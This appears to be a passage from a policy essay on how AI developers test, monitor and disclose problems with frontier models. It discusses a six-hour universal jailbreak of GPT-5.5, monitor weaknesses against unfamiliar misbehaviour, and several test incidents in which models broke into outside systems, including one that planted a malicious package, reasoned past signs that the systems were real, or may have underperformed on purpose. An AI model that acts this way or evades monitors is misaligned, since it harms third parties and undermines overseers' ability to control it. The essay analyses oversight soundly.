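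GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI reported one success in ten attempts, while The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gave AISI's figure as two in ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies best to poorly protected companies. But OpenAI planned to offer the model to the general public, so the safeguards had to distinguish attackers from ordinary programmers and legitimate security researchers.

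AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works across many requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not establish whether the final configuration withstood attack because of what OpenAI called "a configuration issue in the version provided".

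OpenAI also had evidence from campaigns in which outside red teamers tried to get the model to help with serious attacks. It reported that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from those campaigns. This evidence is relevant but limited, because blocking attacks that testers have already found is easier than withstanding a new search by experts who know the defence has changed. OpenAI's statement also concerns the jailbreaks from its own campaigns, and it did not report a successful retest against AISI's.

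Accounts differ on which version was faulty. OpenAI's wording suggests that AISI had received a faulty copy, which would mean that nobody outside OpenAI had tested the real safeguards. The Decoder reported that the problem was in the deployed version, which would raise the question of whether the public had also received a faulty copy. OpenAI is the more direct source, but it also has the most to lose.

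Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He objected that AISI could neither finish checking the updated safeguards nor make OpenAI wait until it had. He accepted that those safeguards might be robust, and that OpenAI's monitoring of users and banning of suspicious accounts gave further protection. In the formula above, AISI's earlier work had a high $q$, since it found a serious flaw within hours, but the updates made its results a poor guide to the released safeguards.

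The same system card contains a milder example. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, with the biological content filters switched off. These versions differed slightly from the released model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released one. The model itself still refused many requests, which limited what SecureBio could conclude from one of its practical tests. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, had a version that refused fewer requests for its own biological tests.

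### Models already at work inside the company

A developer's staff may use a model for weeks before it is ready for release. OpenAI's evidence on GPT-5.5 included records of employees' coding sessions with a "pre-final" version. Inside the company, a model may be used on the developer's own code and research, where it could do damage that filters on the public product wouldn't prevent. Testing the release version comes too late to prevent such damage, and testers who have only outside access to the model don't learn what it has been doing inside the company or how closely it has been monitored.

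OpenAI tried to assess part of this risk itself. It took recorded internal coding sessions, had GPT-5.5 replay the last step in a simulated environment, and used an automated monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 behaved slightly worse than its predecessor in several categories, such as ignoring limits on which code it might change. Nearly all the misbehaviour was minor. The rate at grade 3 was 0.01 per cent for both models, and the monitor never gave a 4.

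How reassuring this is depends on whether the monitor would notice a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested this by removing the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions and having it grade examples of that kind again. Of the cases that deserved a 3, the monitor still graded 95 per cent at 2 or higher, but it gave a 3 to fewer than half. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases graded 3 or 4, so at the time they would probably have missed more than half of the serious cases of an unfamiliar kind. OpenAI said it was building further stages of review to catch them.

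METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, however, an outsider could not tell whether it had become more trustworthy or had learned to evade the monitors. Better testing at release would not settle this. Someone would need to know how the company had trained the model and what its monitoring had recorded, which METR thinks requires deep access to internal systems.

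Testing a model can itself cause harm. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argued afterwards that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm" and that outsiders should test models during training. This would help with risks that arise before release, but the model would still change after the test. A developer would therefore need to commission outside tests both during training and just before release.

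### Motive and opportunity

Some tests are weak because qualified people and money are scarce. METR spent only about one working day per model trying to get the best performance from several models by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and no developer's release date imposed that limit. Good tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test of hacking ability would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

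Late changes to a model are often a good sign. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards partly because AISI had broken them, whereas a developer that ignored its testers could have released the version they tested. Security is also a reasonable ground for restricting some kinds of access, because a leaked copy without safeguards would be dangerous. This may explain why a government institute gets a less restricted version than a small nonprofit does, but not why the nonprofit gets only a week.

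These explanations all leave out the release date, which the developer controls. If experts are scarce or a late change needs checking, the company can wait. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without waiting for AISI to verify the final safeguards, which suggests that it valued the earlier release more than the additional check. This is not evidence that it feared what AISI would find. OpenAI had invited AISI to test the model, and it reported both the six-hour jailbreak and the failed verification in its system card.

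The Financial Times report comes closest to evidence of motive, because people involved in the testing described shorter tests at a company under competitive pressure. But the motive they described was haste, not a wish to avoid bad news, and they were anonymous, so the public cannot question them about what they saw. xAI's answer is compatible with haste, a wish to save money, confidence in its own staff or a preference for not knowing. Showing that a developer avoided a finding on purpose would take something like an internal message rejecting a test because of its likely result, or a pattern of shorter tests whenever early results looked bad. None of the cases here includes either.

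A flaw is equally dangerous whether testers ran out of time to find it or the company deliberately avoided finding it, so the distinction matters less to the public than it would in a court. It doesn't help evaluators much either. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that short tests and limited access both result from evaluators' need to stay on the companies' "good side".

Repeating tests after a release would help distinguish between these explanations, because the final version is then available and testing it can't delay the launch. SecureBio plans to rerun its GPT-5.5 tests on the released model, and OpenAI could likewise give AISI a correctly configured copy of its safeguards. A developer that still refused a repeat test several weeks after release could no longer blame its release schedule.

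## How fully and how soon are bad findings reported?

In 2026, several AI models under test or in internal use broke into outsiders' computer systems. These incidents are a good measure of how quickly developers report bad findings, because the public can sometimes learn when the break-in happened and when the company found out, as well as when the company disclosed it. For an ordinary test result, the public usually learns only the date the system card came out.

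A long wait can mean either that the company didn't notice the break-in or that it noticed and kept quiet. The table lists the incidents in the order they happened, where the dates are known.

| Incident (2026) | Company learned of it | Those affected were told | Public was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test, January | August | Unknown, but by early September | Early September |
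| Three other Claude models break into three organisations during tests, from April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one organisation later, date unknown | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during a test, May | Unknown; the evaluator says it told developers in late July | Unknown | 18 September, after a press report |
| OpenAI agents hack RubyGems, a service that distributes software, May | Unknown | Unknown | By mid-September, day unknown |
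| OpenAI model breaks into an Australian Medicare portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online during a UK AISI test, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August, by AISI |
| Meta model breaks into outside systems during a test, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August, day unknown |

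The dates of the Hugging Face attack and its discovery come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* mentions the RubyGems and Meta incidents only briefly.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

Anthropic began looking for break-ins by its own models on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents by the next day. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an Israeli security firm, built the exercises. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet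 access, but they did have it because of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

Anthropic published its account six days after identifying all three incidents, but the earliest dated from April. O'Neill and Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed anything. Anthropic conceded that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) gives the same dates but attributes them to Anthropic.

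The review also missed some runs, including the January break-in. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. It explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found no other case as serious.

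OpenAI was also slow to detect its Medicare break-in. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions" of training and test runs. The size of the review helps explain why it took weeks, but not why OpenAI's monitoring missed the break-in in June. The Australian government also missed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

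Hugging Face announced the attack on its own systems before OpenAI had worked out who was responsible. But in Anthropic's first three incidents and in the Medicare case, the public would probably have heard nothing if the developer had not searched its records. Searching creates the same incentive problem as testing, because it costs money and may turn up something embarrassing. A developer missing from the table may have contained its models well, may not have searched, or may not have reported what it found.

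### From knowing to telling

The Medicare case is the best-documented example of late disclosure. OpenAI had asked an unreleased model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

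OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the incident. It reported a "security vulnerability" to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the next afternoon. The government then took two weeks to tell the public. The agency had to confirm the vulnerability, the Prime Minister's office did not hear of the incident for nine days, and officials worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. OpenAI was therefore not responsible for all of the 97 days between the break-in and the announcement.

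OpenAI apologised for the break-in and for its own response to it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported. He promised that OpenAI would notify those affected immediately in future, and said it was reviewing tests back to November 2025.

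Kwon's remark suggests that OpenAI had waited until it had a fuller picture, but the picture it then gave was inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI also described activity on three other Australian health and crime-statistics services. At one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appeared to be public.

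Google decided not to tell the public about Gemini's break-ins, and confirmed them on 18 September after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Irregular, which had run this test too, said it had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). If that included Google, the company had known for at least seven weeks before it confirmed the break-ins. Google said it had contacted the affected companies, but the published accounts don't give a date. Google also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

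According to Engadget, Google told the Journal that the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because they had done the companies no harm. It also did not regard them as misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, because Gemini had stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real system. But Google was judging the harm done by its own model. A harmless break-in also reveals the same flaw in a test environment as a harmful one, and other developers were using the same evaluator.

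Gemini stopped in all three runs, but this is also limited evidence that it would stop reliably. One of Anthropic's models had likewise abandoned its attack when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic later reran that model from different points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so Anthropic concluded that the stop may have been luck. Three stops are better evidence than one, but if Gemini stopped only half the time, it would still have a one in eight chance of stopping in three independent runs.

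### First accounts and later corrections

Anthropic's first report was quick, but it gave too favourable a picture of the models. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

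Anthropic had tested the explanation by editing the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the target was real, then letting the model continue. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning, which led its models to dismiss signs that they were on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

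Some facts about the damage also appeared only later. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows. In its September summary, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic said its early analysis was weak because it wanted to publish promptly, which is plausible. It had also warned in July that its understanding might change, and it corrected itself publicly. The date of a first announcement is a poor guide to how complete that announcement was. A company can be both prompt and careful by telling affected organisations immediately what happened to their systems, and publishing its explanation of the model's behaviour after testing it.

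### When the evaluator's own set-up fails

Irregular had its own reason to keep quiet. Evaluators usually report other people's mistakes, but this failure came partly from Irregular's own test environment. In the Gemini test, a fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model had internet access it wasn't supposed to have. An evaluator that publicises such an error may lose customers, face claims from the organisations its test exposed, and help its rivals. The developer also has little to gain from publicity, so the two parties that know most about the failure may both prefer silence.

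The evidence doesn't show that Irregular acted on this incentive. It told developers in late July, helped Anthropic with its review, and said it had fixed all the known problems. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so Irregular may not be solely to blame. Still, the public did not learn about Gemini from Irregular's notices to its customers, and other evaluators could not learn from the error until somebody published it.

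The UK's AISI reported a problem from its own testing. Its researchers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. AISI found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. AISI is a government body and does not depend on developers for income, which may have made the problem easier to admit, but it still had a reputation to protect and needs developers' cooperation. We cannot tell from one report how often evaluators disclose their own failures.

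### What transparency scores measure

Two studies from December 2025 compare what developers publish in general, not only about break-ins. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on their disclosure of specified facts about their models, such as training data sources, risk test results and the effects of use. They asked companies for transparency reports, collected the information themselves for six that did not supply one, and let companies respond.

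The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies tended to publish results from capability and risk tests, but often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without this, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or the answer was already in its training data.

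The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the fall in 2025 doesn't only reflect a change in openness, because Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI. However, scores also fell at several companies they had assessed before, by 14 points at OpenAI and 29 at Meta, and some companies stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. Scores also depend on effort, as companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers did considerably better.

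In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined companies' promises rather than their disclosures. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

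Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly justifying the change. Outsiders find it hard to tell a sensible update from an unjustified weakening if a company doesn't publish its revisions and the reasons for them.

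The scores depend partly on judgement, since scorers have to decide how far a vague sentence meets a criterion. The criteria are also demanding for a young industry. They follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who is one of the scorers, so a company that manages risk well in some other way might lose points. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework contained certain commitments, not how good they were or whether the company kept them, so Anthropic could rank first and still not notice the break-in of January 2026 for seven months.

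Neither study can show what share of a company's bad findings it publishes. Suppose one company runs ten tests, gets three bad results and publishes everything. Another runs 30 tests, gets nine bad results, and publishes ten of the tests, including three of the bad ones. The two sets of published results look the same, although the second company has hidden six bad results. To tell the companies apart, a scorer would need to know about the unpublished tests, which public documents rarely disclose.

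### The penalty on openness

A company that publishes a detailed safety argument gives critics more to attack. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

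Let $H$ mean that the model can cause severe harm in this way, $S$ that it is as good at acting undetected as the most skilled humans, and $A$ that it understands its own situation well enough. DeepMind's argument was

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H.$$

The argument's first premise is that the model would need both abilities to cause severe harm, and its second is that the model lacked at least one of them. The logic is valid, so a critic has to challenge one of the premises or the definitions. DeepMind supported the first premise with published literature and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests.

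In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged both premises of the safety case and several of its definitions. Six reviewers spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" and had not said whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or across all of Google. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on the model's deployment or had written it only as research.

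The reviewers disputed the first premise by citing accidents that had caused great damage without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes after installing faulty software. These accidents show that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks, but they don't fully refute the premise, because DeepMind's claim concerned a model that pursues hidden aims. Knight Capital's loss was also below the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as one threshold for severe harm.

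They criticized the tests more strongly. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, and some of the tests overlapped, so they provided less independent evidence than their number suggested.

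Barrett and colleagues also praised the safety case as unusually explicit, commended DeepMind for releasing its tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They warned that published criticism like theirs could discourage developers from sharing safety cases, and said they had tried to be constructive for this reason.

Suppose two companies have safety arguments with ten serious weaknesses each. One publishes its argument, and reviewers find six of the weaknesses. The other publishes nothing, so reviewers find none. Someone who counts known weaknesses will trust the second company more, although the two arguments are equally weak. In Grossman's theory, buyers would avoid this mistake by assuming the worst about the company that disclosed nothing. But reviewers can examine only published arguments, and "this company published nothing" is a less interesting finding than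 six specific errors.

It is uncertain how much this penalty affects developers' decisions. Barrett and colleagues described a risk but offered no evidence that any review, including theirs, had led a company to publish less. Wan and colleagues found that five of the largest developers scored in the middle of their index, and suggested that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. Fear of criticism could explain the middling scores, but so could the cost of preparing the information or a wish to keep secrets from rivals.

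Silence can also hurt a company if the facts come out anyway. Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay in telling his government as well as for the break-in, and Google had to explain to a newspaper why it had told the public nothing. Transparency indices can add to the harm, because a company earns no credit for an item on which it discloses nothing. They offer less protection to a company that publishes a detailed argument, because it earns credit mainly for providing the information, and a reviewer can still expose every mistake in its reasoning.

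## How do contracts and payment affect what hired evaluators say?

An outside evaluator who has seen a bad result can sometimes tell the public what the developer left out. The evaluator's contract determines whether they may do so, and their hopes of future work may affect whether they want to. These contracts are normally confidential, but the appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's agreements with people who test its models before release. OpenAI chose the excerpts and calls them "illustrative", so a particular evaluator may have better or worse terms.

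### What the contracts let evaluators publish

Under the first excerpt, the evaluator, or "Supplier", may use its work for research and academic publication only if the use isn't commercial, it discloses no confidential information, and OpenAI has approved the text in writing. In some cases OpenAI owns the work and licenses it back to the evaluator for these purposes. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI to respond and doesn't limit its grounds for refusal.

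OpenAI could use this clause to hold back any unfavourable finding, even about a model already on sale. Approval could also come too late. If an evaluator breaks a model's safeguards four days before launch and OpenAI takes three weeks to approve the report, customers will start using the model before they can read about the weakness. But prior review also protects the public, because a report might include working instructions for an attack or blame the model for a fault in the evaluator's test. Mistakes are quite likely when an evaluator has had only a few days with the model.

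The same excerpt makes the outputs of unreleased models confidential, along with anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the general public can't use it on the proposed publication date, and this applies to each version separately. Releasing a model therefore doesn't let evaluators publish findings about its unreleased versions, from which testers often learn the most. The version without safeguards is never released to the public, so its capabilities stay confidential until OpenAI agrees otherwise. The clause would also cover an early version that deceived its testers before OpenAI retrained it, and a model that only OpenAI's staff used.

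OpenAI has good reasons to keep test outputs confidential. Rivals could learn from them what its next product can do, and some answers from a model without safeguards would be dangerous to publish. Stating only that testers had found a serious weakness would reveal much less, but the evaluator needs permission for that too.

Another excerpted clause makes the contract's terms confidential. This could hide the fee, the time allowed, the subjects the evaluator agreed to avoid and the approval clause itself. Confidentiality has an ordinary commercial purpose, since other evaluators could use a published fee in their own negotiations. OpenAI has now disclosed some terms itself, and SecureBio was able to publish how many days it had with Astra, so the confidentiality clause doesn't always keep testing conditions secret.

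In January 2025, critics faulted the research institute Epoch AI for disclosing its funding from OpenAI late, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Epoch had developed FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which OpenAI had reported a score for its o3 model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed the score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation. Readers needed to know about the funding to decide how much weight to give Glazer's opinion, although the funding was not evidence that the score was wrong.

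Secrecy about contracts also makes it hard to know how many evaluators a developer hired. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and five evaluators each have an independent 50 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of them misses it is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97 per cent. Now suppose a reader thinks the model has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and then sees one clean report. If the developer can block the other reports and the public doesn't know that they exist, the reader should raise that estimate to only about 51 per cent. If the reader knew that the developer had hired just one evaluator, the same report would justify raising it to 67 per cent.

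An evaluator's own security rules can add to this problem. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. METR applies them to its relationships with developers and its funding, as well as to access to unreleased models. These rules reduce leaks, and without them a developer might share less. But an evaluator could disclose that an assessment took place without disclosing anything it learned.

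Under the last excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. The excerpt refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" instead of a "Supplier", so it may come from a different kind of agreement. Some evaluators may therefore have no time limit.

Developers now replace their models within months, so a finding that became public after two years would probably concern a model that few people still used, though it could still show whether the company had described the model honestly. The exception for trade secrets could keep some information confidential for much longer. A trade secret is, roughly, information that its owner takes care to protect and that is valuable because rivals don't have it. A training method clearly qualifies, and may well still give OpenAI an advantage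 after two years. It is less clear whether a weakness in a safeguard qualifies, and an evaluator who thought it didn't might have to risk a lawsuit to publish it.

This excerpt is otherwise more generous than the first. Under its confidentiality terms, researchers may publish non-commercial work on results from a publicly available version without OpenAI's written approval. They may also disclose what a law or court order requires, if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A legal duty to report a danger would therefore override the contract.

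### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and says no payment depends on the results. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It also lists reports that evaluators published after its review, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1.

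These reports show that OpenAI approves some publications, but not how many it has refused or what it has asked evaluators to cut. The contract also gives OpenAI more power than the review's two stated purposes require. OpenAI could fix this by promising in the contract to approve every report within, say, 30 days unless the report contains confidential information or a factual error.

Even then, the two sides could disagree about what counts as an error. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and a company could sincerely call either way of counting misleading. It would help if evaluators could publish such disagreements. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, its open-weight models. It asked outsiders to review its methods for estimating how dangerous someone could make the models by further training, then recorded which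 recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

None of the published clauses gives evaluators a matching right to approve OpenAI's summaries of their work. OpenAI could quote the most reassuring sentence of a mixed report in a system card while the full report awaited approval. It doesn't always select in its own favour, since it published AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but the contract terms it has published would not have required it to disclose that result.

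### How an evaluator can be swayed without a bribe

A fee that doesn't depend on the results removes the simplest reason to write a favourable report, but the evaluator may still hope to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator has a 90 per cent chance of renewal after each contract. It can expect $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$ further contracts on average. If a harsh report lowers the chance of the next renewal to 80 per cent, with later renewals unaffected, the expected number falls to $0.8 \times (1 + 9) = 8$. The evaluator loses one contract on average, even though its fee for the current one is unchanged. If the chance is 80 per cent for every later renewal too, the expected number falls to four.

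Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" This pressure is greatest for an evaluator with one large client. An evaluator with twenty clients can afford to lose one, but there are too few frontier AI developers for an evaluator to have that many.

Evaluators who take no fee still depend on AI companies for access to their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and free computing. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that these benefits give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shared a research centre with some developers'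 staff, and that some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has described how a developer can discourage criticism without threatening anyone. It can become a little less willing to collaborate, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against a critic, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. She was writing from her own experience about researchers and company employees in general, and didn't say that any of this had changed a METR report. But she had signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when she left the company, and thought it had probably had some effect on her. Her concern was that developers should see her as someone who kept agreements, so that they would trust her with confidential information, and she did not fear a financial penalty.

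Shares from an earlier job create a more direct conflict. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some technical experts for assessments may come from AI companies and usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Barnes sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She could sell only at certain times, and OpenAI did not let her give the shares away instead. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company.

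Such rules can't cover shares an evaluator might own later. Someone who hopes to work for a developer next year may not want to embarrass it this year. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, which should make leaving less tempting, though a developer's shares could be worth far more than the salary. The hope of a job could also encourage evaluators to report serious flaws, since a developer that wants good testers may prefer people who have found them. Barring everyone with connections to developers could exclude many qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

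A company can also get a milder report by choosing an evaluator who is less likely to find flaws. Suppose three honest evaluators have a 90, 60 and 30 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw, because they use different methods. If the developer picks one at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 60 per cent. If it picks the third, the chance is 30 per cent. A clean result from an evaluator picked at random should raise a reader's confidence that the model has no serious flaw from 50 to about 71 per cent, but a clean result from the third should raise it to only 59 per cent. Over time, the third evaluator would also get more work and could hire more staff, even if developers weren't consciously seeking leniency and just found that firm easier to work with.

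Other business with the same client adds to the pressure on hired evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic hired Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address this possible conflict of interest. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's evaluation work, but it disclosed this publicly.

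Koivula and Tlaie compare such arrangements to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud in the early 2000s. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. They also cite research on financial auditing as showing that these incentives bias findings in management's favour. This is probably the best evidence that the danger is real, but it comes from another industry. Financial auditors work to detailed accounting standards, against which researchers can compare their judgements. AI evaluators have more freedom in choosing and interpreting their tests, which leaves more room for bias and makes that bias harder to measure.

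The evidence from the AI field consists mostly of people describing incentives. METR admitted that it had a reason to be cordial, but it did not admit to softening a finding. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". This was a prediction, and Fathom promotes a system of government-licensed evaluators that would address the problem.

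METR published reports of new vulnerabilities in the systems that two companies use to monitor their internal AI agents, Anthropic in March 2026 and OpenAI in October. METR relied on both companies for access, so the reports are some evidence against the idea that needing access keeps evaluators silent. But outsiders can see only the criticisms that evaluators publish, so they cannot tell how many were left out or toned down.

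### The evaluators' finances in 2026

Evaluators that don't depend on a developer's money have less reason to please it, and some evaluators now have much more money of their own. The entry for 14 August 2026 in METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR declared to the US tax authorities for 2024. If donors will pay the commitments over several years, the comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the 2024 figure covers a single year, but the increase is still large. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said that each of its three main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether.

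METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC. The new commitments come to more than $1.4 million per full-time employee, so METR can refuse a developer's fee without much difficulty. It told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. But METR still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, however much money it has.

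METR lists foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and Britain's AISI among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It began to receive institutional-scale funding from the Audacious Project, run by the conference organisation TED. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does, however, receive free computing from AI companies, in an amount it calls "significant".

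Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view of fees. It generally asks clients to pay a fair market price because it believes evaluation should become a normal industry in which evaluators earn a living. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This last rule is sensible because a company could use a generous grant to reward an evaluator for a report without mentioning the report. But Apollo still depends on repeat work, and METR's approach works only for evaluators that can attract donors.

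Smaller nonprofits don't have METR's choices. Founders Pledge, which directs entrepreneurs' charitable donations, describes grants of $500,000 to a team at FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, both to test whether AI models manipulate people. The larger grant is less than 1 per cent of METR's new commitments. A single contract from a developer could make a big difference to a smaller nonprofit's budget.

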